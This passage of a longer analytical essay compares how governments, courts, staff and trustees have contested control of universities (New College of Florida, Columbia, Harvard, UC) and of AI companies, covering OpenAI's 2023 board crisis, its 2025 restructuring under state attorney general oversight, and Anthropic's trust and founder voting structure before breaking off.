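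The way Chalmers' board is appointed had a more immediate advantage in 2023. That year, the Swedish government appointed the outside members of state universities' boards for only 17 months instead of the usual three years, saying that the boards needed more expertise in security. Critics saw a threat to the universities' autonomy. The decision did not apply to Chalmers, because the government does not appoint its board in the same way.

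The differences that matter between Chalmers and the Hungarian universities concern the people in charge, since Hungary's foundations were rich too. Those foundations would have looked much more like a safeguard if a sitting minister had not chosen every first trustee, if the trustees had served fixed terms, if politicians had been ineligible from the start, and if the senates had kept their say over budgets. A foundation keeps control with whoever first receives it, so a government that fills the board before transferring control gives up very little.

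### Trustees, faculty senates and tenure in the United States

At American universities, a board of trustees has final legal authority, including over the budget and the choice of president. Trustees of private universities often choose most of their successors, while the governor or the legislature usually appoints the trustees of public ones. Trustees normally leave courses, academic standards and some disciplinary matters to the professors, who act through an elected faculty senate. Because the senate's powers usually come from the university's own rules, the trustees or administrators can often take those powers back.

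Individual professors have stronger protection through tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons. The standard text is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges. It calls for freedom in research, publication and classroom teaching. After a probation of at most seven years, a teacher should have tenure, which the university may end only for adequate cause, at retirement or in a genuine financial emergency. A teacher accused of misconduct should receive written charges and a hearing, and both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case.

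The 1940 statement is not a law, so it binds a university only if the university adopts similar rules in its contracts or regulations, as many have. Tenure protects professors' jobs but not the senate's powers, so a university can lose most of its self-governance without dismissing any tenured professors.

### New College of Florida: a new majority in 25 days

New College of Florida is a public liberal arts college that had fewer than 700 students in 2022. Its board has 13 seats. The governor fills six, the body that oversees Florida's state universities fills five, and the elected leaders of the faculty and the students hold one each. On 6 January 2023, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, appointed six trustees at once, including the conservative activist Christopher Rufo. The oversight body, most of whose members the governor also appoints, soon added a seventh sympathetic trustee, creating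 a majority.

On 31 January, the new board removed the president, Patricia Okker, and chose Richard Corcoran, a former Republican speaker of Florida's House of Representatives, as interim president. It abolished the diversity office. In April, it voted six to four to deny tenure to five professors who had passed the earlier stages of review, and in August it moved to end the gender studies programme. More than a third of the faculty had left by the next academic year. Corcoran later became the permanent president.

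The college's protections had little effect. Professors who already had tenure kept it, but that did not help the five candidates or give anyone a veto over the new president. The state senate declined to confirm one of the governor's appointees, but this did not change the college's direction. The AAUP sanctioned the college in 2024, a public rebuke with no legal force.

### Columbia: a settlement that weakened the senate

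Neither a governor nor the president can appoint the trustees of a private university, but universities such as Columbia depend heavily on federal research grants. In March 2025, after protests about the war in Gaza, the Trump administration froze $400 million of Columbia's funding over what the White House called antisemitism and harassment on campus. The administration demanded a mask ban for protesters, new rules for demonstrations and tougher punishments. Columbia accepted the demands with some changes on 21 March and signed a final agreement in July.

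TRT World's *Columbia University agrees to $200M settlement with Trump admin* (2025) reports that Columbia would pay the government $200 million over three years and another $21 million to settle an employment discrimination case. It also agreed not to consider race in admissions and hiring, and to vet international students more strictly. In return, the government would restore the vast majority of the grants it had stopped. Columbia admitted no wrongdoing, and its acting president said the agreement "safeguards our independence".

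Columbia University's senate lost power. *One year after Trump's $400 million ultimatum, a different Columbia* (Otterman, 2026) describes how the university moved the panel that disciplines students from the 111-member senate, which professors lead, to the provost's office, and students no longer serve on it. Administrators also took over the rules for protests. More than 70 students who had briefly occupied a library in May 2025 then faced expulsion, suspension or the loss of their degrees. Columbia defends the new process as more efficient and consistent. In March 2026, a state judge cancelled the punishments of students who had occupied another building in 2024, finding that Columbia had broken state law and its own rules.

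The settlement also assigned an outside monitor to check that Columbia kept its promises. Sulkin (2026) reports in *What Happened to Columbia's Antisemitism Monitor?* that by January 2026 insiders were complaining that the university had not cooperated with the monitor. If accurate, the complaint suggests that a government that extracts promises from a university without controlling its board may still struggle to enforce them.

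Other universities also settled. *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025), a running count, lists the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill as the seventh. In *Extorted Compliance*, the AAUP calls such deals a threat to academic freedom and to professors' share in governance.

### Harvard and the University of California: the courts step in

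The US government sent Harvard a broader set of demands, covering its governance, teaching, admissions and handling of protests, and Harvard refused them. The government froze more than $2.2 billion in grants and then sent letters ending them. In September 2025, federal judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation for the refusal. She also found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and payments have resumed, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026).

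The government appealed, and at the hearing on 5 October 2026 its lawyer barely defended the accusations against Harvard. The argument was now about which court should hear the case, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The government says that ending a grant is a contract dispute, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, where people seek money from the federal government. Harvard says that the case is about retaliation and violations of free speech, which an ordinary federal court can stop.

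This technical question matters a great deal because, if the government wins, a university might have to do without its grants while it sues for the money, and laboratories cannot easily wait. The government can cite recent Supreme Court rulings in its favour. Two of the three appeal judges seemed doubtful about its position, while the third, whom President Trump had nominated, pressed Harvard on whether it could bring its claims without a contract. The court did not rule that day.

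Harvard has won other cases as well. In August 2026, a judge dismissed a government lawsuit that accused it of a hostile environment for Jewish and Israeli students. On 2 November, another judge dismissed a suit demanding data on individual applicants, though the government may file it again. Free Beacon's *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court* (2026) puts Harvard's legal costs last year at $126.6 million. The university also faces a higher tax on its endowment, and few others could afford a similar fight.

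Between January and July 2025, the federal government ended more than $900 million in grants at the University of California, nearly $600 million of it at UCLA. Researchers sued in their own names without waiting for the university to act, arguing that agencies were punishing them for their research topics. Lower courts ordered the government to restore almost all of the grants, and an appeals court agreed that the government had probably violated the researchers' right to free speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2026 (CalMatters, *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026), which leaves the rulings in place but does not make them binding on courts elsewhere. Like the professor in the Hannover case, the researchers could defend academic freedom without the permission of their university's leaders.

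### Testing the governments' reasons

The Trump administration's strongest legal argument is that universities taking public money must not tolerate discrimination against Jewish students. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Harvard's task force on antisemitism had called for some of the reforms that the government wanted, so the concern had some basis. But the law requires the government to take certain steps before punishing anyone. Before suing, according to Harvard Magazine's *Judge Dismisses Case Demanding Harvard Admissions Data*, officials must determine that a university will not comply voluntarily, obtain the attorney general's approval and tell the university exactly what it has failed to do.

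At the October hearing, Judge Sandra Lynch said of the funding cuts, "There was no investigation." A former Justice Department lawyer had already alleged that officials pushed universities to settle based on inquiries that were rushed or incomplete, or that had found no violation, according to Arab News' *Whistleblower alleges political pressure, lack of evidence in antisemitism probes targeting schools* (2026). The claims are unproven but consistent with what the judges saw in the Harvard case.

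No university has a permanent right to federal grants, and an elected government may decide what future research to fund. Ending existing grants because of a researcher's views is different, because under the American doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not make people give up a right such as free speech to receive a benefit. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes universities' dependence on federal money, told NPR that the cuts were a "blatant violation" of this doctrine (*Trump has sued universities for billions. Here's what the strategy tells us*, 2026).

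The way agencies chose which grants to cancel also undermines the claim of careful stewardship. CalMatters reports that they searched grant applications for words such as "diversity", and the researchers' lawyers say the agencies ended projects on leaf diversity and aquatic insects. A cancelled $36 million grant for dementia research had included a diverse range of patients because the first Trump administration required it. On 3 December 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend a ruling that in effect stops the government from ending awarded grants solely because the president's priorities have changed (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*).

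One reason given for changing New College's board was political balance. DeSantis's officials argued that the college had put ideology ahead of learning, and hoped to model it on Hillsdale, a conservative Christian college in Michigan. This reason is most persuasive at a public college. Florida's voters elected the governor, the law lets him appoint trustees, and taxpayers have a legitimate interest in a small college with weak enrolment. The change of board was not state capture in the strict sense, because the governor acted within general law. But balance would mean adding views that a college lacks, and the new majority closed a programme it disliked and refused tenure to professors whom academic reviewers had approved. A governor from the other party could use the same seats to do the reverse.

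Hungary is harder to excuse, even though parliament passed the law. A minister chose trustees who would serve for life and select their own successors, which would have preserved the government's influence after voters had removed that government. Elections give a government its authority to oversee universities, but under this arrangement the next election would not have changed who controlled them.

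The EU also used money to change how universities were governed, so the method alone does not distinguish oversight from capture. The EU acted under an existing regulation, published its findings, gave Hungary two months to respond to its first notice, and defended the ban in court. It lifted the ban after Hungary changed its rules. The American government cut off the money first, and judges had to ask for its findings afterwards.

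### What each route needed to work

Taking over a board requires the legal power to fill most of its seats quickly. DeSantis had enough vacancies in Florida to do this in a month, and Orbán had the votes in parliament to create new boards. Neither needed professors' consent. Staggered terms would have slowed DeSantis, and a rule like the one in Baden-Württemberg, where professors can block the election of a university leader, would have forced either government to bargain. Keeping control is harder than gaining it. Hungary's trustees had lifetime seats and a basis in the constitution, but these protections lasted only until an opponent won enough seats in parliament to amend it.

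Financial pressure works only if the university cannot manage without its grants and the government can stop payments before a court reviews its reasons. The university's leaders must also prefer settling to fighting and be able to change the rules without the university senate's agreement. All of these conditions held at Columbia. Harvard also depended on federal money, but it could afford to fight, and a judge restored its funding within months.

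The California researchers could sue without a wealthy university's support because the grants were for their own work and the courts let them bring the case. Researchers at an AI company that relies on government contracts normally have no grant or contract of their own, so they could not bring such a case if the directors gave in to the government.

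## OpenAI: the board that dismissed its chief executive, and the foundation that followed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an unusual board for a business of its size because the directors did not answer to its investors. In November 2023 the directors used that independence to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff turned against them. Unlike the researchers in California, who could ask a court to restore their grants, OpenAI's staff had no legal claim, and they had no vote on who sat on the board. They prevailed within five days by threatening to resign, and most of the directors lost their seats. Two years later, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a reorganisation of OpenAI on condition that a nonprofit kept control of the business.

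### A board that owed investors nothing

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter write that donations could no longer pay for the research, so in 2019 the directors moved the staff and the business into a new company that could accept investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and ended up with 49% of the company. A holding company controlled by the nonprofit owned the other 51% on behalf of the nonprofit, the staff and other investors.

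These investors had few rights. The company capped their profits at a multiple of their investment and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. A notice advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and make it safe and beneficial for everyone. Microsoft owned almost half of the company but had no seat on the board.

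The directors were therefore responsible for guarding the mission, and no one could override them. Investors who objected to a decision could only complain, withhold further money or take their business elsewhere.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman was chief executive, Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

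At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman in a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made its work harder. It gave no example. Fried and Reiter collect press reports that suggest several complaints. Some directors thought Altman was turning research into products too quickly. He had clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic. The board had also learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release only after it happened.

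Four of the six directors' votes were enough to dismiss Altman, but the directors had prepared almost nobody for it. Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the announcement. Over the weekend it pressed privately for Altman's return, while Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led a campaign by other investors. OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was defensible as a statement of the directors' legal duties, since they owed nothing to investors, but it was a poor way to win over people whose jobs were at stake.

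On Sunday the board replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. It told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

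The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the new board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### Why the staff's threat worked

About nine in ten employees signed the letter, but it would have meant much less without Microsoft's offer to hire them. Microsoft could replace the computers they would leave behind and already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI and ChatGPT, but with almost nobody to run them.

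The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares close to worthless. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 Harvard Law Review note that calls employees with shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. At a trial in May 2026, Sutskever estimated his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

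The signers had a financial interest, but many probably also sincerely believed that OpenAI was good for the world and that its directors were about to destroy it for no stated reason. It is impossible to tell from the letter how many would have signed if they had owned no shares.

### Correction or defeat

On a favourable reading, the staff corrected a small, unaccountable board. Four unelected directors removed the head of one of the world's most important AI companies, explained themselves in a few vague sentences and considered it acceptable for the company to disappear. The staff overwhelmingly rejected the decision. Under the German court's reasoning in the Hannover case, a loss of confidence on that scale would by itself have justified removing the directors.

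OpenAI's employees also lacked some of the conditions of self-governance. The Max Planck Society's senate elects its president by secret ballot, and a researcher who votes there has no shares whose value depends on the result. OpenAI's employees signed a letter by name during a weekend of crisis. They had no candidate to compare with Altman, and the alternative to his return appeared to be the end of the company.

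Critics see the outcome as the defeat of a safeguard. The board existed to protect the mission when it conflicted with investors' interests. Investors could not outvote the board, so one of them offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, which made the board's legal powers nearly useless. A board that must back down whenever its decisions threaten the share price gains little from formal independence.

Testimony in 2026 strengthened this second reading. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, arguing that they had in effect stolen a charity. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner told the court the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single incident, concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever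 says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the memo was 52 pages long and he had spent about a year gathering the evidence. He had also discussed removing Altman with Murati over a long period.

In similar recorded testimony, Murati accused Altman of telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman denied the central charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News.

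Two of the letter's most senior signers therefore had serious complaints about the man whose return they were demanding. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. At least some of the 700 signers feared a collapse, and their signatures are weak evidence of confidence in Altman. However, the witnesses had their own interests. Toner was defending her decision to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded companies that compete with OpenAI.

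An earlier review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired, reached a milder conclusion. It found in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the new board had replaced the directors the review criticised. Even so, the review's account of the motive fits Toner's testimony fairly well. Directors who depend on a chief executive for information cannot judge whether a product is safe if they cannot trust him, so the dispute about candour was also about whether the board could do its job.

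The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune. He lost because he had sued too late, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026). No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

The evidence suggests that the directors had a defensible reason to act but carried out the decision badly. They could not name a successor the staff would accept, and they withheld the evidence that might have persuaded people. More legal power would not have helped them, because they already had all they needed. They lacked a group inside the company that understood their reasons and was willing to stay.

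### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, remove the cap on profits and leave the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. It wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the cap. Under this plan the nonprofit would have hired its own staff and funded work in health care, education and science, while the company ran the AI business.

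Opponents included labour leaders, foundations and other nonprofits, who petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But state attorneys general also had a say in the decision. A nonprofit's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and attorneys general enforce that purpose because the beneficiaries usually cannot. OpenAI's beneficiary is "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice notes in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

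Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel review. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

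### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it alone the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders may remove directors only with two-thirds of the votes that the Foundation does not hold, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could dismiss up to three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

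At the restructuring the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, and staff and other investors held 47%. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares this with the nonprofit's previous stake, which was reportedly only about 2% but came with a right to all profit above the caps. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

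The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the starting valuation of about $500 billion, that implies a company worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The concern is reasonable, since the body that can stop a release now gains financially from rapid growth.

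The company needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create new shares with votes on directors, under the agreement with California published by the California Department of Justice (2025). But the agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the Foundation's special shares, so a future board could surrender control. California's attorney general would usually receive 21 days' notice of a change that reduced the Foundation's rights.

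OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Under the new structure, the Foundation has no special authority over AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety.

### The same people on both boards

After the restructuring, the Foundation's board had eight members, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. When the Foundation considers removing a director of the company, nearly all of its board members are therefore judging themselves or a close colleague.

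Delaware and California required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. If an existing director left the company's board to meet this requirement, six of the eight Foundation directors would still sit on both boards. California also requires directors with both roles to take annual training on the duties of each. This may help conscientious directors, but it is no substitute for an independent opinion.

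Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That goes slightly too far, because the directors tried to do so in 2023 and failed. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that the whole enterprise has functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

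Not For Private Gain also suggests that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's special shares could protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against an unwelcome takeover bid from Musk. These powers can help the mission by keeping out a hostile buyer, but they also protect managers who have stopped serving it. The Foundation meets most of the conditions for board capture, because its directors choose their own successors and can replace the company's board, on which most of them sit.

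### The power to stop a release

The safety and security committee is the strongest part of the new structure. It belongs to the Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all of the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

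An unusual rule in OpenAI Group's charter supports this power. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against shareholders' financial interests. Under the charter, a director who follows this rule does not breach any duty.

Suppose a new model passes OpenAI's tests, but the committee blocks its release for two months because it thinks the testers had too little time. Shareholders lose money and have almost no chance of winning a lawsuit. If the committee instead approves a model it should have stopped, the researchers who warned against it cannot sue either. The rule protects directors who choose caution, but nobody inside the company can use it to make them cautious.

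The committee's scope is also uncertain, because "safety and security" could cover a large share of an AI company's decisions or only the final check before a release. Part of the definition is in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not covering lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with public ones. It also questions whether part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

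### State attorneys general as a check

Two state officials now have supervisory powers over OpenAI that no one has over an ordinary company. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware's statute alone would not require. The attorney general may hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to examine a proposed sale or change of mission. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, though the company's board decides who qualifies as independent.

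OpenAI also agreed to keep its 2018 charter, a statement of principles. The charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with another responsible project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain considers this an important concession but points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

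This supervision addresses the main weakness of the 2023 board, which had nobody above it with a regular duty to question it. The attorneys general can in principle intervene if the Foundation keeps a director who is undermining the mission, or if the safety committee approves a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Jennings has warned that her office will go to court if necessary.

The attorneys general have ordinary legal authority. Charity law applies to every nonprofit, the agreement with California is public, and a San Francisco court decides disputes about it. The arrangement therefore meets the test for lawful oversight rather than state capture. The attorneys general did not cut off money first and look for a legal basis later, as happened with Columbia and Harvard.

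Even so, it gives politicians a way to put pressure on the company. Both attorneys general are elected, and a mission to benefit "all of humanity" is broad enough to justify almost any demand. An attorney general running for higher office could tell the Foundation that the company's answers about an election, or its work for the military, harmed humanity and that the directors responsible should be removed. A court would probably reject a weak claim, but a company preparing to sell shares might concede quietly to avoid a public lawsuit.

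The California agreement contains a mild example of how an official with power over one question can obtain something on another. Its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and its opening paragraphs mention jobs and tax revenue. Neither has much to do with AI safety. The headquarters commitment is subject to the directors' duties and the mission, so it hardly threatens OpenAI's independence.

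Weak state oversight seems the more likely danger at present. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political strength to control OpenAI. They cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's observation that state offices are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits well. California also wants OpenAI's jobs, which gives the company some influence over its supervisor. Having two states involved helps, because if OpenAI persuades one office, it must still satisfy the other.

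### A federal stake in the company

None of the commitments to the states deals with pressure from the federal government. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. There may be good security reasons for such a request, but OpenAI's safety committee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, while the officials were deciding who could use it.

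Ziady also describes early talks about giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, a holding then worth about $42.6 billion. OpenAI's executives proposed that other leading AI companies do the same and that a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund hold the shares for the public. Altman argued that citizens should share in the profits from AI. The plan might need an act of Congress, which would give it the democratic approval that private talks lack.

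A 5% stake would give the government a financial reason to favour the companies it regulates, but not the power to choose directors, because the Foundation alone appoints them. A safety rule that delayed every new model by six months, for example, would reduce the value of the public's shares. A government shareholder might protect the company from regulation as much as threaten its independence.

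### Ben & Jerry's risk

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard researcher Idan Reiter think that OpenAI's reformed structure still leaves it exposed to a repeat of 2023, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Guardians who answer only to themselves and aren't rewarded for success may harm investors, which a supporter could accept for the sake of the mission. They may also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which benefits nobody. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

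The first example is the dispute between Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. Those directors held nine of the board's eleven seats, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The directors could still influence business decisions. By their own account, they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the local economy depended on.

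Their 2021 decision to end sales in Israeli settlements conflicted with Israeli law, which forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. Leaving the settlements therefore meant leaving Israel. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence to the public announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors had not agreed to this and publicly objected.

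Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, though the company had also just published disappointing results. Its 2022 settlement gave the Israeli distributor, previously a licensee, ownership of the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand.

The independent directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which became independent in December 2025. Magnum limited the directors to nine years of service, including years already served. That removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

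Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they feared he was careless about safety. He returned, the directors left, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers left later. The directors had also nearly wiped out the investors. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 restructuring changed little, because the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and are still allowed to ignore profit on safety questions.

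They do not expect another crisis soon. OpenAI presumably chose its present directors because they would behave differently, and rivals have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would achieve less. Engineers could also take an abandoned project to another firm. The risk grows over decades because nobody can predict who the later directors will be or what they will care about, just as nobody at Unilever in 2000 foresaw a fight about Israel.

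Fried and Reiter also dispute the view, held by some people, that foundation-controlled Danish companies are a reassuring precedent. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research, so it wants roughly what other investors want. The OpenAI Foundation's mission may require the company to give up profitable products, which makes a serious conflict with investors far more likely.

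### How far the argument holds

The more common criticism of mission guardians is that they do too little. The Harvard Law Review note on "superstakeholders" predicts a gradual drift towards profit, and Weissman makes a similar criticism of OpenAI. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen and add that guardians may also do too much. The same board can fail in both ways at different times, and at OpenAI doing too much seems to have made doing too little more likely. Directors who have seen their predecessors lose their seats for confronting the chief executive have a strong reason not to do the same.

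Two cases are a thin basis for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. The Ben & Jerry's directors arguably exceeded their powers, since Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott did not fit the company's historical mission or its promise to be nonpartisan. That points to a problem with how the founding documents limited the directors and who could enforce those limits. A clear mission and a quick way to settle disputes about it might have prevented much of the damage. If the courts allow Magnum to remove the directors, that would also show they were less insulated than they seemed.

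The lesson of the OpenAI case depends on why the board acted. If the directors dismissed Altman because he misled them, as Toner testified, his return did not directly reverse a safety decision, but it defeated their attempt to make the chief executive answerable to the board, which is arguably worse for the mission. Microsoft's offer and the staff's shares contributed as much to that defeat as the way the directors obtained their seats. Directors elected by investors would probably have avoided the crisis, as Fried and Reiter suggest, but perhaps by tolerating the conduct that Sutskever spent a year documenting.

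One proposed remedy is an override like the one Anthropic's investors have, which gives the final decision to people with money at stake. The attorneys general supervise OpenAI instead. This fits its mission better because they represent the public, but they may seldom intervene.

### Preparing for a stock market listing

The 2025 restructuring made most of the changes investors wanted before a listing. It replaced capped profits with ordinary shares and ended the nonprofit's claim to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain suggests that this claim would have been hard to reconcile with a public sale of shares. In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially sent a draft registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* quotes the company as saying it had plans that were "likely easier as a private company".

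Altman said in September that OpenAI would not rush its IPO, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. By December the company had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors had shown less interest than it hoped in a larger sale. The draft remains confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI proposes to change the Foundation's rights. Any amendment removing the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors would need the Foundation's consent and advance notice to California.

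New share sales will reduce the Foundation's 26% stake unless it buys more shares or receives more through its warrant. Its power to appoint directors does not depend on that percentage, so it could keep control with a much smaller stake. A listing would make it easier for employees with shares to sue over the company's public benefit duties, because the lower ownership threshold for listed companies would apply. Even if they won, OpenAI Group's charter would protect directors without a personal conflict of interest from paying damages.

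## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and employee votes

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims. Buyers got a stake in Anthropic's profits but very little say in its decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which guards the company's mission, elects most of the directors. Seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide.

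All seven founders had worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Israel told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors owed investors nothing, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the mission, and the trust only chooses directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the company wanted stability but that a similar crisis was still possible. The voting rules support Hadfield's view, because a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive and the trust can choose that majority.

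### How the founders gained a majority

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. It also released the earlier drafts it had sent confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A deal lawyer compared the drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) and found that the first gave the founders no special votes. A later draft added a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote.

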